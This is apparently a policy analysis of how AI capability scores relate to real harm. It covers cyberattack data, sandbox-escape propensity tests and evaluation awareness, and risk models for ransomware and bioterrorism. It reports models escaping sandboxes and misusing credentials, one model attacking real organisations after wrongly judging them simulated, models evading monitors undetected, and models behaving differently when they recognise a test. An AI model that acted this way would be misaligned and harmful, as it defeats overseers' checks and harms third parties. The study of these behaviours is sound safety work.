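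This is evidence that AI is contributing to harm, but it only partly supports using AISI's series to predict that harm. The series measures how long a task the best models can complete, while these attackers used cheap models on easy targets. In the risk equation, AI mainly increased how often people start an attack. A better indicator for this danger might be the cost of having a cheap model search a thousand ordinary company websites for known flaws. Epoch estimates that the best downloadable model is six to seven months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity, according to Mantell and Stewart. Harm from cheap models may therefore come half a year or more after a rise in the leading scores, and comparing the two in the same month could miss the connection.

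An earlier NCSC assessment judged that by 2027, AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. It got the direction right, and a forecast made in advance is better evidence than an explanation afterwards. However, serious attacks were already increasing, and the forecast gave no number, which made it hard to get wrong. The "marked rise" has no published number either, so nobody can compare its speed with AISI's doubling times.

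### What else could explain Japan's numbers

Japan publishes figures on breaches of personal data, which companies must report to its Personal Information Protection Commission. Reports of unauthorised access rose sharply in October 2026. The figures come from *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
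|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1,256 | 3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate of reported breaches in October was five times September's and 15 times the previous year's average. *Double Trouble* states that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools, but the commission's figures don't show what share did, so the increase may not all be due to AI. Even if AI was behind half of October's reports, the other half would come to 26 a day, more than twice September's total rate, and something else would have to explain much of the increase.

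A few attacks may have produced many reports. Companies often store customer data with the same outside provider, so one break-in can affect all of them. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that a November attack on a Japanese service called KARTE led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each had filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October. It came too late to affect the October figure, but similar attacks may have done so. A private research firm, MM Research Institute, counted only 237 breaches of all kinds in November. The two sources probably count different things, though it is possible that breaches suddenly became much rarer.

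Reporting and detection may also have changed. Companies must report a breach within a few days of discovering it, so a report filed in October may concern an attack from the summer. News of other breaches can prompt a company to check its own systems. AI-driven attacks may be overrepresented among discovered breaches, since the NCSC describes the current tools as noisy and easy to detect. But the Japanese data leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total could be higher. Xinhua notes that the figure of 260 million people affected since April, about twice Japan's population, includes many people counted more than once.

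Cheaper access needs separate treatment because it could allow AI to cause more attacks even if the best models don't improve. If a reseller halves the price of a six-month-old model, more criminals can afford to use it, and attacks may rise in a month when no capability score changes. A government that wrongly blamed the newest models might delay their release without reducing attacks.

AI probably explains some of the increase. The Japanese surge came soon after the NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks begin to rise. The daily rate also rose fivefold within a month, which is a lot for a gradual change in reporting habits. But the available data can't show whether AI accounts for a tenth of the increase or most of it.

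### How defenders can reverse the trend

A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that makes the software. Horne said in November that major providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. At that point, experts had not seen a matching rise in attackers' use of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced the rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements can be true, because attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses without using the newly discovered ones. The evidence may also have taken time to reach the agency.

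Harm can fall while both AI capability and the number of attacks rise. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year and 2% succeed, which gives 200 breaches. AI then makes attacks cheaper, and attempts triple to 30,000, but it also helps defenders cut the success rate to 0.5%, which gives 150 breaches. If defenders cut the rate only to 1%, there would be 300 breaches, even though the capability score could be the same.

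Which case is more likely depends partly on how quickly organisations install fixes. A software maker can repair a flaw within days, but a hospital that waits months to update remains exposed, and the fix can show attackers where to look. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects attackers to gain more in the short term because AI systems that defend networks on their own are not yet reliable enough. Yet the agency says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. A government can therefore reduce this harm a good deal even if it can't influence how capable models become.

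### Data that would allow a real check

To test whether rising capability causes more harm, a government would need to record when each attack happened, how the attacker got in, what damage it did and whether there were signs of AI use. It would also need to group reports of the same attack. If Japan had counted break-ins as well as affected companies, officials could have seen how much of the October surge came from shared providers.

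Investigators could estimate the share of attacks that involved AI from a random sample. If they examined 100 of Japan's 830 reports and found signs of AI in 40, the share would be about 40%, with a margin of error of roughly ten points. The estimate would probably be too low, because some attackers leave no trace of the tools they used. Repeating this every few months would still show whether the share was growing, as long as investigators used the same criteria and attackers didn't become much better at hiding their use of AI.

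Another test is to compare the ways attackers get in. If AI mainly helps them exploit software flaws, breaches through flaws should grow faster than breaches by routes where AI helps less. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites a report by the telecommunications company Verizon in which attackers got in through flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but officials need the absolute numbers, because the share can rise without any increase in breaches through flaws. If 20 of 100 breaches involve flaws one year, and better password protection then prevents 35 of the others, the share rises to 31% although the number involving flaws is still 20.

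Reports also depend on what companies notice and disclose, so a government could collect its own data. It could keep a fixed set of decoy servers online, with the same known weaknesses every month, and record how often attackers find them and how long a break-in takes. Attacks on the decoys could not rise because companies report more or fall because companies patch faster. To learn whether patching works, the government could compare breaches at companies that install fixes quickly with breaches at similar companies that install them slowly.

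GPT-6 Astra already has the maximum score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anyone who compared attacks with scores on this test would see a flat capability trend, so any further rise in attacks would appear unrelated to AI progress. A useful comparison would track both the best models and the cheap ones that attackers actually use, on tasks that neither group has mastered.

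## Tracking how models behave when they may know they are being tested

Cyberattacks have victims who report them, so a government can compare a capability trend with breach records. It has much less evidence when the danger comes from a model's own behaviour. The extreme case is loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. Evaluators look for early signs of this with propensity tests, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave and record what it does.

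Loss of control also lacks a pre-AI baseline, and known cases of AI agents breaking out of their restrictions are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million internal transcripts that found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems.

Testing can change the behaviour under study. A bookkeeper who knows the firm is running a phishing drill will read emails more carefully that week, so the drill reveals little about an ordinary week. Similarly, a model that recognises a test may act differently than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

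### A fall from 39% to 3%

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported results from a deliberately weakened sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials (such as passwords) or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

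Two weeks later, Anthropic published a fuller account of a test of this kind, called Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that the test gives a model a routine task in an insecure sandbox and places something outside it that would help finish the task. A Chinese news summary, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), adds that Siren has 26 sandbox designs and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never ask the model to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use anything outside. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the insecure one to protect real systems.

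Siren separately measures how often a model reaches outside, uses what is there, and uses it without reasonable authorisation. Anthropic calls the last of these misaligned. Misaligned use fell from 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 to between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, but these newer models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. The Siren percentages and the release figures may count different things, so they don't form a single series, but both fell by more than 90%.

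The rates also depend on the instructions. When Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits, and told models to stop and report if they lacked access, the models reached outside it 68% to 96% less often. Evaluators who want to track a propensity over time therefore need to keep the instructions fixed. Anthropic cautions that these rates are not the probability of the same behaviour in real use, where few tasks are as tempting.

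### How often models recognise a test

UK AISI separately tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. AISI's tests differed from Anthropic's, and a model can consider this possibility without acting on it.

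Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring whether awareness affects what a model does. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The gap is serious because awareness could have made the model more careful or more reckless.

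Models from other developers are also getting better at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers scored higher than its predecessors.

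This benchmark measures whether a model can spot a test when asked, not how often it considers the possibility unprompted. Even the ability is hard to track over time. Asking every model the same questions lowered some scores by up to 0.08, which is more than the 0.05 difference between the oldest and newest OpenAI models in the study.

### Three explanations for the fall

Newer models may have done better in the sandbox tests because they behave better, because they recognise tests more often, or because their training included similar situations. Each explanation implies different behaviour outside the original test.

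| Explanation | A more realistic version of the test | A new kind of test | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better behaviour | Failures stay rare | Failures stay rare | Failures become rarer |
| Better recognition of tests | Failures rise | Failures stay rare if the model recognises this test too | Failures may be as common as before |
| Training that fits the test | Failures stay rare if the situation is familiar | Failures rise | Failures become rarer only in familiar situations |

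Anthropic has not fully established the cause, though its researchers think that training models to respect boundaries may have helped. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a similar disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better in another evaluation because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

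Suppose Mythos 5.2 would still use outside resources in 39% of scenarios it took to be real, but never when it recognised a test. For awareness alone to bring the overall rate down to 3.1%, the model would have to recognise the test in 92% of scenarios. That is conceivable given AISI's figure of 96%. But if awareness prevented misbehaviour in only 43% of scenarios, the share in which it affected a choice in Anthropic's audits, the rate would have fallen only to about 22%.

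A comparison of two other models also suggests that awareness is not the whole explanation. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had similar awareness scores in Anthropic's audits (35% and 36%), but Mythos 5.1's rate of misaligned use in Siren was about eight times Opus 5.5's, or more. The audits used different scenarios from Siren, so Opus 5.5 may have found Siren easier to recognise. Still, better behaviour or training that fits the test probably accounts for some of the difference.

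Training has fitted models to tests before. The review *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR found a form of deceptive behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 when it reworded the prompts from a published experiment, but not when it used the original prompts. METR concluded that training had fitted the model to those particular prompts. Anthropic also found that one set of test scenarios for the earlier Sonnet 4.5 closely resembled the model's training material. During the later stages of training, the share of those scenarios in which the model mentioned a possible test rose from 20% to 80%.

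Anthropic now runs Siren before each release to decide which behaviours to address. If it trains models on similar scenarios, Siren will become a weaker test of how they behave elsewhere. To guard against this, Anthropic could have outsiders write a separate set of scenarios and keep them out of training.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5, which had internet access, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also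 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test could make the same mistake when deployed.

The sandbox results probably reflect some real improvement in situations like those tested. They don't show how far the improvement extends to other situations, so a government should not assume that misbehaviour in real use has also fallen by 90%.

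### What a clean record proves

Suppose a future model passes every scenario. If its true failure rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. The earlier calculation for 20 years without a biological attack used the same reasoning.

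| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Fairly few trials without a failure are therefore enough to rule out common misbehaviour, but ruling out a rare disaster takes an impractical number. The trials give only an upper bound on the failure rate, and the actual rate may be far lower.

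The trials must also be independent. A clean record on 1,700 independent scenarios would give a bound of about 0.2%. But if a model's behaviour depended entirely on which of Siren's 26 sandbox designs it was in, there would be only 26 independent trials and the bound would be about 11%. The right figure for Siren would be between the two.

The bound also applies to real use only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent trials but recognises 960 of them as tests and behaves well for that reason. Only the other 40 show how it acts when it doesn't recognise a test, so the bound for that behaviour is 3/40, or 7.5%, instead of 0.3%. If it recognises every trial, the trials give no bound for real use, and adding more of the same kind doesn't help.

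### Opening the evidence to inspection

These calculations require details that a headline percentage leaves out. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. She would therefore prioritize producing much more concrete evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions.

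Cotra, who works at METR, sees three benefits. Companies could learn from each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid development than company employees, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one.

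*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which assesses Anthropic's latest ratings, supports her concern. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned behaviour remains low, but he thinks the company gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel. If he is right, outsiders can't tell what result would have led to a different rating.

Developers withhold some evidence to protect intellectual property, and Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) with redactions. Cotra accepts that such limits make complete openness impossible. METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, included an appendix on methods but left out its prompts and code. Keeping test scenarios private also guards against contamination.

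These reasons justify withholding training methods and the exact wording of tests. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the number of trials, how many were distinct, what counted as a failure, or whether the model had trained on similar scenarios. A developer could publish all of this without revealing any test questions. An outside evaluator could check whether the material that must stay private changes the conclusion, although readers would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

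### Evidence from outside the tests

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as a combination of audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs AI agents that search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

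Records of real use show how often problems arise in ordinary work. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported one group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. The same model misused outside resources in 12.7% of Siren scenarios. The two figures cover different behaviour, but a large gap is unsurprising because ordinary tasks rarely offer such opportunities. Policymakers need both kinds of evidence. For example, if one task in 10,000 offered a way out of the sandbox and a model misused 1% of those opportunities, it would do so on average once in a million tasks.

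A falling number of alarms doesn't necessarily indicate better behaviour, because monitoring counts only what the monitors catch. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, describes a test in which AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, while earlier models had stayed below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The model was following instructions, so these results measure its ability to escape undetected.

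A developer can estimate how much its monitors miss by adding known examples of misbehaviour to the records. If the monitors catch 60% of these and also find 30 real cases, there are probably about 50 real cases in total. The estimate will be too low if real cases are harder to spot than the examples.

Incident investigations provide detail that routine records lack, but they depend on a thorough search. Anthropic's initial scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, in which the model also had internet access. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would not give a useful failure rate, because the model probably had no opportunity to break into a real system in most of them. In AISI's July test, where every run had internet access, the rate of unsanctioned actions was 21%.

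Some incidents also happen before the usual external tests begin. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face incident happened well before the final version of the model, which outsiders have usually tested. Apollo wants external evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but that doesn't undermine its point about timing.

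Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models it studied. Such signals may reveal awareness that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning, but on their own they don't show that awareness caused the behaviour.

An experiment can come closer to answering that. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing these internal signals changed how safely a model behaved. Anthropic could weaken the signals in Mythos 5.2 and repeat the sandbox test. If the 3.1% rate rose to 20%, test awareness would explain much of the improvement. If the rate barely changed, better behaviour or training that fits the test would be a more likely explanation, although the researchers might have failed to suppress all of the model's awareness. Outsiders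 can't run this check without access to the model's internals, so a regulator that relies on propensity tests should ask the developer for the rates with and without the signals weakened.

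## Converting test results into estimates of harm

Converting a test score into an estimate of harm means estimating who would use a model for attacks, how often they would succeed and how much harm each successful attack would cause.

SaferAI published a method for doing this in December 2025, and GovAI has made similar estimates for biological attacks and computer worms. Murray and colleagues divide SaferAI's method into six steps:

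1. Choose the risk scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose risk indicators, which are measurements, such as benchmark scores, that serve as indirect evidence about the quantities.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation.

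### From a scenario to a formula

SaferAI chose its nine cyberattack scenarios from 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method. For each scenario, it calculates:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

This is the equation used earlier for invoice fraud, with the frequency of attacks split into two parts. Experts can then consider separately whether AI would attract new criminals and whether it would let existing ones attack more often.

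The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps. SaferAI takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that groups hackers' actions under 14 goals, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. SaferAI counts a goal as a step only if failing at it would end the attack. Experts estimate each probability assuming the attacker has completed the previous step, so SaferAI can multiply them. If an attacker has two independent ways to achieve a goal, one success is enough. Suppose tricking an employee works 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 20% of the time. An attacker who tries both gets in with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

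It isn't obvious how finely to divide a scenario. Experts find narrow questions easier, and their answers show where AI helps most. But a list of specific ways to break in will leave some out, and an expert who estimates the overall chance of breaking in can take those into account. Experts may also picture different attacks when they answer narrow questions, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could really happen. SaferAI stops dividing a step once an expert can estimate it, or when data exists for the step as a whole.

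### The baseline without AI

The baseline comes from police, government and security-company reports, and from case studies of past attacks. Much of this data covers the two or three years before the study, when few attackers relied on AI. The data is limited because attackers rarely describe their failures and companies often keep breaches quiet. SaferAI warns in notes beside several of its published estimates that the source material is weak.

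A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To find out whether such a review would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario and rewrote the reasons to match. For example, they raised the chance that an attacker runs malicious code from 50% to 85%, and lowered the chance of collecting the victim's files from 90% to 25%. The reviewer objected to all three. He suggested about 60% for running malicious code and doubted that collecting files would be much of an obstacle.

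This is only mildly reassuring, because the reviewer knew that some values might be false and was looking for errors. Two of the three changes were also very large, and he called the third, a rise from 70% to 90%, only "a little high". The test suggests that an alert expert can notice a badly wrong number, but it doesn't show that the original numbers were right.

### Asking experts what a score would mean

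There are no data on how many more companies criminals would break into if their AI model scored 60% instead of 40%. SaferAI therefore asks specialists for numerical estimates, using a structured procedure called expert elicitation. In a 2025 pilot, it linked scores on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles described earlier, to a single quantity in a risk model. The full method covers every quantity that AI might change substantially, and adds BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, as a second indicator.

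SaferAI asks experts about specific benchmark tasks rather than percentage scores. It picks about five tasks from each benchmark that cover the range of difficulty, and asks a question of this form about each one: if this were the hardest task a model could solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to the model could write the malware the group needs? "Solve" means succeeding more than nine times in ten. The model would also handle the easier tasks and would usually fail at harder ones. Experts should consider what else such a model could probably do, since criminals would rarely face the exact task in the benchmark.

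Experts consider slightly different questions for each kind of quantity. For the number of attackers, they consider whether the model would tempt less skilled people to attempt an attack. For the chance of success, they consider which defences would still work however good the model was. For damage, they consider whether AI could, for instance, help criminals obtain a larger ransom.

The procedure is called the IDEA protocol, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first makes estimates alone and writes down the reasons. The group then meets to discuss the largest disagreements, while experienced forecasters question the reasoning. Afterwards each expert estimates again alone, and SaferAI combines the second set of estimates. The experts don't have to agree or change their answers.

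To reduce overconfidence, every estimate has four parts:

- the lowest plausible value;
- the highest plausible value;
- the expert's best guess;
- how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within the range.

Someone who gives a range of 10% to 30% with 60% confidence is less certain than someone who gives the same range with 90% confidence, so the simulation spreads the first person's estimate more widely.

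Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. One ransomware scenario had ten quantities and five difficulty levels, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. To save effort, the team didn't ask about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time, because AI could hardly improve on that rate.

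### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each attempt ten ransomware attacks a year on small companies. They get into the network in 50% of attempts. In 60% of those cases they gain control of the important machines, and in 40% of the cases where they gain control, they lock the files before anyone stops them. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. Each success costs the victim $50,000.

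100 × 10 × 0.12 × $50,000 = $6 million a year

Experts then consider a model that can solve a certain medium-difficulty task. They think it would attract 30 more groups, let each group make 12 attempts a year, and raise the chance of getting into a network from 50% to 60%. The chance that an attempt succeeds would then be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144.

130 × 12 × 0.144 × $50,000 ≈ $11.2 million a year

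The uplift in risk is 11.2 / 6, or about 1.87, so the damage nearly doubled even though none of the three quantities rose by more than 30%.

An official may want to know which change matters most. The obvious approach is to change one quantity at a time and note how many dollars it adds, but the answer depends on the order. Adding the 30 groups first increases the damage by $1.8 million, while adding them last increases it by $2.6 million. SaferAI avoids this problem by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

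ln 1.87 ≈ ln 1.3 + ln 1.2 + ln 1.2

0.627 ≈ 0.262 + 0.182 + 0.182

The extra groups account for about 42% of the rise (0.262 / 0.627). The extra attempts and the better chance of success account for about 29% each. If these estimates were right, deterring newcomers would deserve at least as much attention as keeping intruders out.

Repeating the questions for easier and harder tasks gives a table that links test results to damage:

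| Hardest task the model solves | Groups | Attempts each | Chance of success | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 0.12 | $6.0 million |
| Easy | 110 | 11 | 0.12 | $7.3 million |
| Medium | 130 | 12 | 0.144 | $11.2 million |
| Hard | 180 | 15 | 0.20 | $27.0 million |

An evaluator can now test a new model, find the matching row and read off the estimated damage without consulting the experts again. This is the method's main advantage for anyone tracking a risk over time.

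A real model may solve a hard task but fail an easier one, so the evaluator has to choose the row of the table that fits best. Once a model solves the hardest task, the table can't distinguish it from a much better one. Models have saturated cyber tests quickly in 2026, so SaferAI will need to ask experts about harder tasks regularly, which offsets some of the effort the table saves.

### Combining uncertain estimates

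Experts estimate each quantity as a range, so the estimate of harm should be a range too. SaferAI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each quantity from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results show how likely different levels of damage are, given the experts' estimates.

In each round, the computer uses the answers of only one expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes nothing, and another thinks it doubles each of the four quantities that the formula multiplies. The first expects damage to stay at the baseline and the second expects 16 times the baseline, so the average of their totals is 8.5 times the baseline. Averaging their answers to each question first would give 1.5⁴, or about five times the baseline. That figure is too low because it mixes the answers of people with different overall views.

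The width of a range also affects the average. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, SaferAI uses a formula from project planning:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely damage is $50,000 but it could be anywhere from $10,000 to $330,000, the average is $90,000. Suppose an expert thinks AI would raise the most likely damage to $55,000, but gives a range of only $30,000 to $80,000. The average falls by 39%, to $55,000, because the range is narrower, even though the expert expects AI to make attacks slightly more damaging. This effect mattered in SaferAI's results.

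The simulated range describes experts' uncertainty about average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues say the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare catastrophes, and they recommend modelling those separately.

### Nine cyber scenarios

SaferAI's nine scenarios range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. The nine human experts made estimates for only one, ransomware attacks on small companies by an organised criminal group. For the other eight, SaferAI simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five profiles, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defences, and having it answer the same kinds of questions. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

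Murray and colleagues found that the best AI of late 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by hobbyists, because the simulated experts thought AI already helped to write personalised emails and research victims. A model that solved every task in both benchmarks would raise the risk much further.

None of the four quantities in the formula explained most of the increase across all the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, because the simulated experts thought that attacking more often would increase the risk of getting caught and require more infrastructure. In autumn 2026, however, the NCSC described AI-assisted attackers as faster and more persistent, so they may make more attempts. If incident records show that attempts per attacker are rising quickly, SaferAI should revise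 that part of its models.

Expected damage fell in the remaining two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI could mislead or slow skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average as shown above. The two results therefore provide little evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful. The same effect may have lowered the estimates in some other scenarios.

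Both human and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. Their probabilities were close, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Errors like these compound when the quantities are multiplied. If two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of about 11. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

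It isn't clear which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts sometimes said that a model able to solve harder tasks would pose less risk, although SaferAI had told them that such a model could also solve all the easier ones. Some human answers were odd too. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. A few very high values pulled the human average above the range containing the middle half of the results, so an official who saw only the average would get a more alarming picture than one who saw the median.

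Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help with comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. That is reasonable within the ransomware scenario, where human experts made every estimate. Comparisons between scenarios are weaker, because eight of the nine scenarios depend on a method that differed from human judgement by a factor of ten in the only case where anyone checked.

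The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond. SaferAI could account for safeguards by multiplying the result by the chance that an attacker gets around them. The nine scenarios don't add up to total cyber risk, because the team had to define each one narrowly so that experts could estimate it.

The study shows that test scores can be converted into dollar estimates of harm in practice, and that doing so reveals where experts disagree. The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical models became more capable. Their estimates rose more steeply with the difficulty of BountyBench tasks than with the difficulty of Cybench tasks. This may mean that tests based on real software flaws are more informative about ransomware, although the BountyBench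 tasks may just have covered a wider range of difficulty.

SaferAI has not yet shown that its estimates are accurate. One of its risk models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks that both steal and lock a victim's data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to see, so the prediction could be checked. They also plan to publish predictions about uplift studies before the results are known. In both checks, a correct prediction could still be a coincidence because AI models and attackers' habits change at the same time.

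The "best AI" in these results dates from late 2025, and later models have far surpassed it. The estimates for a model that solves every task are probably now closer to the current situation, but the experts were least certain about them.

### An epidemic started by a lone attacker

Cyberattacks happen every day, so a baseline for them can draw on records, but there is no record of a lone attacker causing an epidemic with an engineered virus. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for GovAI, defines a hypothetical test result and estimates how much the yearly risk of such an epidemic would rise if a model achieved it.

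The result has two parts. A randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory. In a separate study, expert judges give a satisfactory rating to the attack plans that graduates develop with AI. A "lone attacker" means up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and an epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths.

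Righetti multiplies six quantities: the number of people with suitable education and money, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share who could also overcome practical obstacles such as detection, the share who would try, the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

| Estimate | Without this AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People who could carry out the work | 89,000 | 981,000 |
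| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The ranges are Righetti's 90% intervals. The difference of 12,000 expected deaths a year is equivalent to about $100 billion, at roughly $8 million per death. This difference is an average. In most years there would be no attack, but there is a small chance of an epidemic that might kill millions.

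Righetti's central values for three groups of people show where the increase comes from:

| Group | People | Share who could make the virus, without and with AI | Would try each year, per million who could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory PhD | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 |

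Multiplying across each row gives a rough number of attempts per year by people with the necessary laboratory skill. For science graduates with AI, the result is 20 million × 0.11 × 0.06 per million, or about 0.13 a year. Across all three groups, AI raises the rate from about one attempt every 60 years to one every five years. Science graduates account for about a third of the attempts without AI and 70% with it. They are less likely to succeed than specialists, but there are far more of them.

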